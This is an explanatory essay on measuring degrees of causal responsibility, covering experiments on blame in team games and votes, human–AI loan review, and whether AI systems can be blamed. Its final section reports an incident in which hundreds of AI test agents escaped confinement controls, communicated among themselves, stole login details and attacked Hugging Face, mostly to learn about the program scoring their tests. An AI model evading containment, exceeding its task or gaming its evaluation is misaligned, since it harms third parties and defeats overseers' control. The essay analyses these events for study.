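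However, participants also blamed players more for larger errors when the size made no difference to the result. In the *least* condition, an error of 4 drew more blame than an error of 3, although either was enough to lose the round. In a master's thesis on the same game, *The allocation of responsibility amongst multiple causes*, Gerstenberg (2009) asked participants to reverse a result by altering the players' answers as little as possible. They treated several small changes as a smaller departure from what happened than one big change. They would probably have found it strange to count a voter moving 500 of his 1,000 votes as a single change, as Chockler and Halpern's rule does.

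### Chefs who can and can't replace each other

The triangle game results could have a simpler explanation. When several players fail, people may just divide a fixed amount of blame among them, or decide that the task was hard. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) gave teammates different roles to rule this out. They asked 83 education students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to imagine four chefs on a television show, each cooking one dish of a meal with two starters, a main course and a dessert. The team wins if the main course, the dessert and at least one starter succeed.

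If all four dishes fail, a starter chef becomes pivotal once the main course and the dessert both succeed, so his degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the other starter had succeeded, that starter would also have to fail for him to be pivotal, so his degree falls to 1/4. Dividing a fixed amount of blame equally among the chefs who failed has the opposite effect, raising his share from 1/4 to 1/3 because one fewer chef failed.

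In a second experiment, 61 psychology students at University College London judged players in a game that involved clicking on a moving dot, with the same rule for winning. The mean ratings of the player in the first starter chef's position were as follows:

| Who else succeeded | Degree of responsibility | Equal share of the blame | Blame, chefs (7-point scale) | Blame, dot game (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
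| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The other starter chef | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| One of the two indispensable chefs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| Both indispensable chefs | 1 | 1/2 | not tested | 6.95 |

Participants blamed the starter chef less when the other starter succeeded, which equal shares cannot explain. They also blamed him most when he was pivotal. But in neither experiment did they blame him significantly more when one indispensable chef succeeded, although Chockler and Halpern's rule raises his degree of responsibility from 1/3 to 1/2 in that case.

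The rule also fails to explain why participants blamed the indispensable chefs more than the starter chefs when all four dishes failed. Everyone was then two changes away from being pivotal. Zultan and colleagues noticed that a starter chef can become pivotal in only one way, while the dessert chef can do so in two, because the main course must succeed along with either starter. They proposed combining the routes by the formula

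k = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes along each route, and then using 1/(k+1) as before. The dessert chef has two routes of two changes each, so k is 1 and his degree is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a starter chef.

An experiment with forty people in the United States tested this formula on a different team, which won if player D succeeded along with either C or both A and B. When everyone fails, C and D are each one change away from being pivotal, so the original rule gives both 1/2. But D would also become pivotal if A and B both succeeded, so the new formula gives D 0.6. Out of 20, participants gave D an average of 19.25, C 15.35, B 13.35 and A 13.00.

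The formula predicts the right order for these small teams, but it gives strange results for elections. After an 11–0 vote, a supporter could become pivotal in 252 ways, each requiring five other votes to change, so k is 5/252 and her degree of responsibility is 0.98. After a 7–4 vote, she could become pivotal in only six ways, each requiring one other vote to change, and her degree is 0.86. The formula therefore assigns supporters more responsibility for a unanimous result than for a fairly close one. Halpern's rule of counting the ways to become pivotal also made lopsided and close votes harder to distinguish, so the number of ways does not seem to explain why indispensable people get more blame.

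### How much a player mattered beforehand

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, suggested another explanation, that people combine two quantities. *Pivotality* is Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k+1), calculated from what happened. *Criticality* is how important a player seems for the team's success before anyone has acted, so it depends on the rules of the task and not on who later succeeds or fails.

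Their simplest measure of criticality assigns 1 to each player whose success the team needs, and divides 1 equally among players who can replace each other. In the chefs' team, each starter chef has criticality 1/2, and the main-course and dessert chefs each have criticality 1. If all four fail, everyone's pivotality is 1/3, but the main-course and dessert chefs have twice the criticality of the starter chefs. This difference explains why people blame them more, without counting routes.

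One can get the same numbers from probabilities. Let a player's criticality be

1 − P(win | the player fails)/P(win | the player succeeds),

and suppose each of the others has an even chance of success. If a starter chef succeeds, the team wins with probability 1/4, because it still needs the main course and the dessert. If he fails, it also needs the other starter and wins with probability 1/8, so his criticality is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. For the dessert chef it is 1 − 0 = 1, since the team cannot win without him.

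Lagnado and colleagues also considered the pivot probability, which is 1/8 for a starter chef and 3/8 for the dessert chef. They asked 40 people online how critical one player was in teams of different sizes and structures. The simple measure correlated with the answers at 0.97, and pivot probability at only 0.62. In a team of four where each player has an even chance of success, the pivot probability is 1/8 both when all four must succeed and when one success is enough. But participants considered a player much more critical when all four had to succeed. So when people call someone's contribution critical, they don't seem to be estimating the chance that it will decide the result.

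The same participants then saw 36 results, four at a time, and rated how responsible a player was in each. Some groups of four kept criticality constant and varied pivotality, while others kept pivotality constant and varied criticality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean ratings in two of these groups were as follows:

| Comparison | Criticality | Pivotality | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same criticality | 1 | 1/3 | 48 |
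| | 1 | 1/2 | 58 |
| | 1 | 1 | 82 |
| | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Same pivotality, in pairs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31 |
| | 1 | 1/3 | 54 |
| | 1/3 | 1/2 | 25 |
| | 1 | 1/2 | 66 |

Both quantities clearly matter, and in one group of results they conflict. When all four players fail and one success would have been enough, each player has a pivotality of 1 and a criticality of 1/4. When the team needed four successes, each player has a pivotality of 1/4 and a criticality of 1. Chockler and Halpern's rule makes players on the first team four times as responsible as those on the second, but participants held players on the second team more responsible.

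Lagnado and colleagues combined the two quantities in a weighted sum plus a constant. The table shows how well different models predicted the ratings. The last column gives the typical size of the error in points.

| Model | Correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality alone | 0.67 | 22.4 |
| Pivotal or not, alone | 0.74 | 36.1 |
| Chockler and Halpern's measure alone | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| Criticality and pivotal or not | 0.89 | 13.9 |
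| Criticality and Chockler and Halpern's measure | 0.90 | 10.8 |

Adding criticality improves the fit a lot, even after accounting for the combined model's extra adjustable weight. But the correlation of 0.90 is weak evidence for the 1/(k+1) formula itself, because recording only whether a player was pivotal does almost as well. The two measures' predictions for these 36 results had a correlation of 0.97.

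The results with constant criticality are better evidence for a graded measure. The two pivotal players averaged 86 points. The rating dropped by about 28 points when one change was needed to make a player pivotal, and by another 10 when two were needed. The ratio of these drops is about 3 to 1, which matches 1/(k+1), since it falls by 1/2 and then by 1/6. If responsibility halved with each change, as Hilton suggested, the ratio would be 2 to 1. However, the individual ratings for the non-pivotal players had standard deviations of more than 30 points, so 40 participants are too few to choose between the two formulas. The ratings also fell less than either formula implies. A player who was two changes away from being pivotal still got more than half the rating of a pivotal player, while the first formula implies a third and Hilton's implies a quarter.

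### Committee votes and party loyalty

The players in these games fail through lack of skill or luck, but a committee member chooses how to vote. *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios* (Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum, 2015) studied votes directly. Its 208 participants, all recruited in the United States, each judged 17 of 170 invented votes by committees of three or five members. Participants saw how many votes a policy needed, which party supported it, and each member's party and vote. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a member was for the policy passing or failing. They rated only members who had voted for the actual outcome, so the study doesn't test whether people give dissenters a score of 0, as Chockler and Halpern do.

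Ratings fell as members got further from being pivotal, regardless of how many votes were required. This supports Chockler and Halpern's intuition about close and lopsided elections. It also counts against the formula that combines routes. If a policy needs three votes, that formula gives each supporter 3/4 after either a 4–1 or a 5–0 vote.

In a regression, pivotality and criticality alone explained 33% of the variation in the average ratings. Adding party loyalty, the number of members who voted the same way, and whether the policy passed raised this to 62%. In the full regression, being pivotal rather than four changes away from pivotal adds about 12 points to a member's rating. Being the only one of five members to vote a certain way, rather than voting with all the others, adds about 22.

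Gerstenberg and colleagues interpret the 22 points as an effect of surprise, because people don't expect a member to vote differently from everyone else. But their measure of surprise is the proportion of the committee who voted the same way. That proportion also depends on how many people brought about the outcome, so participants may instead have thought that each member of a larger group contributed less.

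Party loyalty had a smaller effect. When a policy failed, participants assigned more responsibility to members who had voted against their own party's policy than to members of the other party who had voted against it. When a policy passed, party made no significant difference. One possible reason is that two effects work against each other. A party's own members are more critical to passing its policy because they are more likely to support it, but their support is also less surprising.

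In the first experiment of *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) separated surprise from contribution by asking 40 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how surprising and how important one member's vote was in each of 27 votes by five-member committees. To predict surprise, the researchers assumed that people first expect members to support their own party's policies, then adjust this expectation after seeing how the others voted. These predictions correlated with the surprise ratings at 0.98. Predictions based on party loyalty alone correlated at 0.95, so most of the surprise came from members who broke with their party.

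Participants' ratings of a vote's importance depended on both its pivotality and the number of people who voted for the outcome. Suppose one policy needs five votes and gets exactly five, and another needs one vote and gets exactly one. Every supporter of either policy is pivotal, but participants rated the lone supporter's vote about 22 points more important than one of the five votes. Chockler and Halpern's rule treats these votes the same. The voter who protested that he wasn't the only one who elected Mr B seems to have shared the participants' intuition.

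Participants rated a vote as more important when it was one of five votes that were all needed to pass a policy than when it was one of two votes for a policy that needed only one. Dividing importance equally among supporters would make the opposite true, since each of the five would get a fifth and each of the two would get half. The fact that any one of the five could have stopped the policy can explain the ratings.

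In a second experiment, the surprise and importance ratings from the first accurately predicted how responsible people thought the members were. Earlier work had linked responsibility to what people expected someone to do. *Go fishing!* (Allen, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2015) found that blame in a cooperative game depended on how rationally a player seemed to act and how close his action was to making a difference. According to *Lucky or clever?* (Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, 2018), however, an unexpected action can earn a person more or less credit, depending on what it suggests about how well he will perform in future.

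### Responsibility and wrongdoing

Most of these experiments used tasks that raised no moral questions, such as counting triangles. Langenhoff and colleagues therefore ran two more with policies that people could object to. In one, some participants judged votes on changing the font of documents, while others judged votes on introducing corporal punishment in schools. Across the two experiments, the importance of a vote mattered more for how responsible people thought a member was, and surprise mattered more for whether they thought he had acted wrongly. So people may think a member who votes for corporal punishment is less responsible for its introduction if it passes 11–0 than if it passes 6–5, but that his vote is just as wrong.

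This fits Chockler and Halpern's own doubts about calling their measure "responsibility". It also limits what the experiments can add to the moral argument. They show that many people intuitively think responsibility depends on the margin, but a shared intuition can be mistaken. Someone who thinks all supporters of a harmful proposal are equally responsible could reply that a close vote merely makes a different result easier to imagine.

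The *bystander effect* is a clearer example of why a better description of people's judgments may not be a better moral standard. People feel less responsible for helping the victim of an attack when others could help too. Lagnado and colleagues cite their model's ability to explain this as a reason for adding criticality to it. Suppose one person's help would have been enough, but nobody helps. Chockler and Halpern's rule gives every bystander a degree of responsibility of 1, however large the crowd. In the combined model, each bystander's responsibility falls as the crowd grows, because more people could have helped instead.

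A bystander who reasonably expects someone else to step in has some excuse. But if he can see that nobody else will help, the victim depends on him as much as if he were alone. If people still hold him less responsible because he is in a crowd, they are probably making the same mistake as bystanders who feel less responsible because others are present.

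## A human and an AI system that approve the same harmful decision

A reviewer who knows that an AI system also checks every case is like the bystander, because he may expect it to catch whatever he misses. Suppose a reviewer at a bank and an AI system both approve a loan that the borrower cannot repay, and she loses her home. How responsible the reviewer is depends on how the bank combines the two approvals and how he reached his own.

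### Three ways to combine two approvals

Let R be 1 if the reviewer approves the loan, A be 1 if the AI system approves it, and L be 1 if the bank makes the loan. All three are 1 in the cases below.

If the bank requires both approvals, then L = min(R, A), as in the forest fire that needs both sources. Each approval is pivotal, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

If one approval is enough and the two judge independently, then L = max(R, A), as in the fire that either source could start. The reviewer would be pivotal only if A were 0, and the AI only if R were 0, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

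Now suppose that one approval is enough but the reviewer always copies the AI, so L = max(R, A) and R = A. If the AI had refused, he would have refused too, and the bank would not have made the loan. The AI is pivotal without any other change, so its degree is 1. The reviewer is not pivotal, because the AI's approval would have been enough without his. He becomes pivotal if we set A to 0 and choose R separately, overriding his habit of copying. Setting A to 0 is the one change needed, so his degree is 1/2.

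The reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2 whether he studied the application or copied the AI's answer. Halpern's modified definition does distinguish the two cases. If he reviewed the application independently, his degree is still 1/2, because his approval and the AI's together are a cause. If he copied, the AI's approval is a cause by itself, so his is superfluous and his degree is 0. That describes his effect on the loan well, but it assigns him less responsibility because he didn't do his job.

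In practice, a bank is more likely to require the reviewer's signature. If it requires both approvals and he always copies the AI, his degree is 1 under either definition, because the calculation depends on what would have happened if he had refused, not on whether he ever would.

A reviewer who never disagrees with the AI can therefore be fully responsible in Chockler and Halpern's sense without preventing any harmful loans. Suppose both must approve each loan, the AI lets through 5% of harmful loans, and the reviewer would let through 20% if he read the applications. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful loans get through. If he copies the AI, 5% get through, the same as if the bank had no reviewer.

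The reviewer may not be entirely at fault for copying the AI's decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how people can come to rely too much on an algorithm's advice even when they keep the formal authority to decide. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), human review turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases. Its remedies include making reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. A manager who allows thirty seconds per application may also be pivotal, if a reviewer with more time would have refused the loan. The manager's degree of responsibility would then also be 1, without lowering the reviewer's.

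### Relying on the second check

Suppose again that the bank requires both approvals. Before deciding, the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the loan is harmful, and he expects the AI to let a harmful loan through 5% of the time. If he approves, the bank makes a harmful loan only if the loan is harmful and the AI misses it. He is then pivotal, so his degree of blame is

0.10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.005.

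If the harm occurs, his degree of responsibility is 1, which is two hundred times as high. His degree of blameworthiness, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it, is also 0.005 if we ignore costs, because refusing would have lowered the probability of harm by that amount.

Without the AI, his degree of blame would have been 0.10. The second check reduces it only because the AI can stop a loan he has approved. If one approval were enough and the two judged independently, his degree of blame would be 0.10 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/2) = 0.0975, because the AI's refusal would not stop the loan.

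The small number also depends on accepting the reviewer's own beliefs. As with the doctor who had not read about a drug's dangers, we can instead use what he should have believed:

| What he should have known | Chance that the loan is harmful | Chance that the AI misses it | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more than he did | 10% | 5% | 0.005 |
| Tests show that the AI misses half of harmful loans | 10% | 50% | 0.05 |
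| The application shows that the borrower cannot repay | 100% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Both of these facts | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Which row applies depends on the reviewer's job. If the bank hired him only to confirm borrowers' identities, he can reasonably leave it to the AI to judge whether they can repay, and the first row seems fair. If it hired him to catch the AI's mistakes, the AI's low error rate is a poor excuse for not reading the application, because his job is to find the few mistakes it does make.

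A reliable second check does make the harm less likely, and nobody can check everything. These are reasons to excuse him, but a small risk on each loan adds up. If he handles 10,000 applications and 1,000 are for harmful loans, the AI lets 50 of these through. He could catch 40 of the 50 by reading the applications, assuming he is as good at spotting the harmful loans the AI missed as any others. He is only slightly to blame for any one approval, but his decision to stop reading allows about 40 extra harmful loans.

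The excuse also fails if both sides use it. Suppose one loan in ten is harmful. The designers set the AI to approve every loan because they expect the reviewer to catch 95% of the harmful ones, and he approves every loan because he expects the same of the AI. Given what each side believes, its degree of blame for each approval is 0.005, yet every harmful loan gets through. Each side should at least have found out whether the other was checking. The Wisconsin court that refused to accept one fire as an excuse for another had the same worry about mutual excuses.

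### Formal models of the pair

Many systems ask for human review only when the AI is unsure. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) models such a system with structural equations. If the AI is confident, its answer becomes the decision. Otherwise, it flags the case, and a person decides after seeing the case and the AI's answer.

They first adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure to the choice of using such a system at all. It counts how much more likely a wrong decision becomes than if people decided every case, and discounts this for the money or time saved. To assign responsibility for one particular mistake, they then ask whether a person working without the AI would have made it too:

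- If a person alone would have got the case right, the AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible.
- If a person alone would also have got it wrong and the AI flagged it, the human reviewer is responsible.
- If a person alone would also have got it wrong but the AI did not flag it, the AI and the designer are responsible.

The last rule holds the AI responsible for not flagging the case, even though flagging it would not have changed the decision. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin defend the rule by judging the AI against the beliefs it ought to have had. In their view, a trustworthy system should always allow that a person might do better.

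The first rule is less convincing when the AI flags a case for review but its wrong answer misleads the reviewer. The rule blames the AI and the designer because the reviewer would have decided correctly alone, even though the AI flagged the case. If he copied an answer that the AI had marked as uncertain, he should share the responsibility.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure the human's contribution over many decisions instead of one. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, reject 1/(k+1) for this purpose because it applies to a known set of actions after the event, while designers need to know how much a person will contribute on average. For a system in which the human has the final word, their measure is

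H(L | A)/H(L).

H(L) is the *entropy* of the final decision, a measure of how hard it is to predict. H(L | A) is the entropy that remains given the AI's recommendation. A reviewer who always copies the AI scores 0, because its recommendation determines the decision. If his decisions are independent of the AI's recommendations, he scores 1.

Suppose the AI recommends approving half of all loans, and the reviewer is as likely to follow a recommendation to approve as one to refuse. If he follows 90% of them, his score on Douer and Meyer's measure is 0.47, and if he follows 99%, it is 0.08. A reviewer who copies every recommendation, and whose signature the bank requires, scores 0 on this measure because his presence makes no difference to which loans the bank makes, but 1 on Chockler and Halpern's because he could have stopped this loan.

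Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that identifies targets and lets a human operator decide whether to attack. They assume the operator combines his own information with the system's as well as possible. If the system is more than twice as good as he is at telling targets from other objects, his share of responsibility falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, close to 0. His share rises if he and the designers disagree about how bad different mistakes are, because he then has reason to override even a very accurate system. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, since the operator may be legally liable for decisions he hardly influences.

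*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that tested the model by having people classify items with a system's help. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants actually contributed and with how much they thought they had. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal.

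A reviewer can score high while doing a bad job. One who tosses a coin for each loan scores 1, because his decisions are independent of the AI's. A low score can also come from careful work rather than copying. If the reviewer and the AI both study every application and are always right, they always agree and he scores 0. A bank can tell careful review from copying only by looking at what the reviewer does when the AI is wrong, for instance by adding some bad recommendations as a test.

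Another approach gives more responsibility to whichever party was better able to prevent the harm. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) gives the example of two driverless cars that collide at a snowy junction because neither brakes. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping in time and the second a 40% chance. For each possible group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the chance of a crash if that group acts as it did and the others do their best to avoid one. They then use the Shapley value to divide the responsibility, which gives the first car 0.64 and the second 0.24. The total is 0.88 because there would have been a 12% chance of a crash even if both had braked.

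The same method works when a human reviewer and an AI both approve a harmful loan. Suppose both approved it automatically, because the reviewer did not read the application and the AI's checks were switched off. Working properly, the reviewer would have missed a harmful loan 20% of the time and the AI 5% of the time, so both would have missed it 1% of the time if their errors were independent. The reviewer's share is then 1/2 × (0.05 − 0.01) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.42, and the AI's is 0.57. The AI's share is larger because it would have caught more harmful loans. But an AI doesn't switch off its own checks, so its share belongs to whoever did.

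### How people divide blame between a person and an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 participants, in which people held a bank employee more responsible when his partner was an AI system than when it was a colleague. Participants read that a two-member team had made mistakes in processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending more than people could repay. The story did not show which member was at fault, and participants divided the responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

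The human's share was roughly 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner. This was true even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually prefer to blame someone else. In one study, participants thought the AI had less freedom to decide for itself, which explained part of the difference. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their analyses, and all four studies used similar loan stories, so it is too early to assume the result applies to other kinds of work.

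*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a smaller difference in the same direction. When someone followed advice to act selfishly, participants gave a human adviser 38 points out of 100 for the decision and an AI adviser 36.

How much the AI decides for itself seems to matter more than whether it is an AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people to judge a story in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. The story had three versions, and participants rated the blame of the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100:

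| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Pivotality does not explain the first row. The user could have prevented the theft by not asking for it, and the AI could have prevented it by refusing, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Participants apparently agreed, since their ratings of how likely the theft would have been without the user and without the AI did not differ significantly. Yet they blamed the user 39 points more than the AI. When Carro and Lagnado instead had an AI give the instructions and a human do the hacking, participants judged the human the greater cause, even when he did just what the AI had done in the original story.

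Results for automated cars conflict. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite Edmond Awad and colleagues, who found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made mistakes, people blamed the system less than the human. They contrast this with a study by Matija Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

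Having a choice also affects how responsible human supervisors feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system offered each participant one, two, four or all six of the possible actions, and participants could also reject every action offered. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants offered only one action felt much less responsible for the crash than the others did, but feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those offered two, four or six.

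None of these participants could have prevented the last crash by acting differently, so the difference cannot be explained by who was actually pivotal. But they may not have known this, and someone with several actions to choose from could easily have thought that another would have worked. The study suggests that a reviewer whose only button is "approve" will not feel very responsible, even if he is technically free to refuse. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this finding by adding a second option that is not a real choice.

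Courts face a further problem, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay damages. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors moved some of its fault to the victim or the user instead of moving it all to the company.

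One juror had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. If a court reduces damages in proportion to the victim's fault, she loses another 15% of her compensation although she has done nothing more. Scaling up the remaining shares to fill the gap left by the AI would raise each of them somewhat. Nguyen and colleagues found that jurors assigned the victim or the user more than this proportional increase in 26 of 95 judgments.

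This problem arises only because the percentages must add up to 100. Degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to a fixed total, so if we decide that an AI with a degree of 1 cannot be blamed, the reviewer and the company keep the degrees they already had.

### Can an AI system be blamed at all?

An AI system can be a cause of harm. But Chockler and Halpern's measure assigns a degree of responsibility to anything that has a variable in the model, including the lightning in the forest fire example, which gets 1/2. So an AI system's degree of 1 for a harmful loan doesn't show that it deserves blame.

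The degree of blame requires an epistemic state, and an AI that estimates the chance of default could supply the probabilities for one. But having probabilities is not enough for blame, since a program that forecasts rain has them too and nobody would blame it for a flood. Beckers, who designed his conditions for responsibility with AI in mind, treats any action that results from a program running correctly as under the AI's control. His condition can be this weak because he is defining responsibility, which is a weaker notion than blame.

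Most philosophers set a higher standard for moral agency. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people usually think that only a person can be a responsible agent, and they associate personhood with free will and consciousness. Faas and colleagues report that the dominant accounts of moral agency exclude computer systems, along with young children and animals. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) also denies that we can assume AI systems are moral agents, but it relies less on consciousness, which is hard to measure. It notes that designers can make a system respond to incentives and can just as easily remove that response. This is a serious problem for blame meant to change behaviour, because blaming a system would work only as long as its designers wanted it to.

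Other philosophers think an AI could qualify in principle. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Semler's argument that something can have the core capacities for moral agency without being conscious. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. An AI might have free will in this sense without being morally responsible, because responsibility also requires the ability to think in moral terms. On this view, the bank's AI is not to blame if it only predicts defaults, but a future system that understood what losing a home means to a borrower might be.

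In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a third position, which separates moral agency from responsibility. On their view, an AI system can be the source of a wrong, and people can hold it to account by correcting it or switching it off, but it is not responsible in the way a person is. Mark Coeckelbergh instead bases moral agency on how people treat the system socially. His view explains why mock jurors blame AI systems, but it would also let a company make its product blameworthy by persuading customers to treat it as a person.

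Floridi and Sanders's position fits the loan case best. The bank should withdraw or repair an AI that approves ruinous loans, and it can do this without deciding whether the AI deserves blame. The designers, managers and reviewer can each still be to blame for what they knew or should have found out. A designer who knew that the AI missed half of all harmful loans but told the bank that it missed 5% is much more to blame than a reviewer who had good reason to believe him.

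## An attack joined by hundreds of AI agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in a single attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents are programs that work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Agents in the test got around the controls meant to confine them and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

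METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, published the fullest independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files containing discoveries, stolen login details, requests for help and work assignments. About 700 of them joined the attack.

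Most of the agents that joined the attack wanted information about the program that would score their tests. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found this motive in 97 and a wish to help the other agents in 21, but had no time to check the classifications closely. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out.

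### How many agents were enough?

Nobody seems to have established how many agents the attack needed. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. But individual agents made the most important discoveries in the attack itself, and METR found it hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The number needed also depends on the outcome in question, since a few agents may have been enough for some kind of break-in, but one as extensive as the actual break-in may have needed many more.

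We can still calculate each agent's degree of responsibility for any assumed threshold. Let Aᵢ be 1 if agent i joins, and suppose the attack succeeds if at least m agents join. When all 700 join, this works like a vote in which m of 700 supporters would have been enough, so each agent's degree is

1/(700 − m + 1) = 1/(701 − m).

If the attack needed only one agent, each of the 700 has a degree of responsibility of 1/700. If it needed 100, each has a degree of 1/601. Uncertainty about m, the number needed, makes little difference over most of its range, because the degree stays below 1/10 unless m is at least 691.

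This assumes, unrealistically, that every agent contributed equally and that none joined because another did. If one agent made a discovery that the attack needed and that no other agent would have made, that agent's degree is 1. The agents also influenced each other. According to METR, the share of agents on the message board who took part rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way in.

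Influence between agents can matter a lot. Suppose the attack needed 100 agents, and they joined in a line, each only because the one before it had. If any of the first 100 had stayed out, the line would have ended too early, so each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1. The other 600 each get 1/2 under the original HP definition, because each becomes pivotal if the hundredth agent holds back. Under the 2015 definition they get 0. The real agents followed a crowd, not a single predecessor, but the example shows that 1/601 could be far too low for the early joiners and too high for the late ones.

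### One variable for the model

Unlike voters, the agents also shared models. METR estimates that about 95% of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Suppose for now that all 700 ran on one model. Let T be 1 if OpenAI's training disposed the model to join such an attack and 0 if not, and let Aᵢ = T for every agent.

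If T changes to 0, no agent joins and the attack fails, whatever m is. Nothing else has to change, so T's degree of responsibility is 1.

Adding T also changes the agents' own degrees under the original definition. Suppose m is 1. If we set T to 0, the other 699 agents hold back, and the attack succeeds only if the remaining agent joins. That agent is now one change, rather than 699, away from being pivotal, so its degree rises from 1/700 to 1/2. The same effect occurs in the election where one voter controlled 1,000 votes, because changing a single variable again changes many choices.

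Larger thresholds give a stranger result. If m is 100, we can set T to 0 and hold 99 other agents at their actual choice to join. The original definition counts only the change to T, so each agent again gets 1/2. The 2005 version rules this out because it requires the attack to still succeed when we apply only some of these settings. If we set T to 0 without holding the 99 in place, the remaining agent attacks alone and fails.

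The 2015 definition gives the most sensible answer. It lets us hold T only at its actual value of 1, so we cannot use T to make the other agents hold back. T is a cause by itself. Any group of 701 − m agents is also a cause, since the attack fails if they all hold back and succeeds if any of them still joins. Each agent's degree is one over the size of that group, the same as before we added T.

| Agents needed (m) | Without T | With T, original definition | With T, 2005 version | With T, 2015 version |
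|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/700 |
| 100 | 1/601 | 1/2 | 1/601 | 1/601 |
| 690 | 1/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| 700 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the 2015 definition, the bank reviewer who copied the AI had 0 responsibility because the AI's approval was enough without his. In this attack, T can have an effect only through the agents, so they remain part of a cause.

If each of the two models has its own variable, the degree of responsibility again depends on how many agents the attack needed. About 665 of the agents ran on the internal model and about 35 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 35 agents were enough, the attack could have succeeded with either model alone, and each model's variable has a degree of 1/2. If it needed more than 35, the internal model's variable has a degree of 1. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as driven primarily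 by the internal model, which fits the second case better.

### Why copies are not like voters

When eleven people vote independently, it makes sense to ask what would have happened if five of them had changed their minds. It makes less sense to imagine 600 copies of a model holding back while 100 identical copies in much the same situation go ahead. Whatever leads one copy to act will often lead others to act too, and a change that stops one will often stop most of them.

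METR found signs that agents came up with the same ideas independently. The agent that started the main message board did not know that other agents had started a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently on the same night. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Stopping the agent that started the main board might therefore have made little difference, since another copy could have done the same thing an hour later.

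The copies differed, however, in their tasks, how much time they had, and which messages they had read. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, but not all. Aᵢ = T is a simplification, though a better one than treating the agents' choices as 700 independent decisions.

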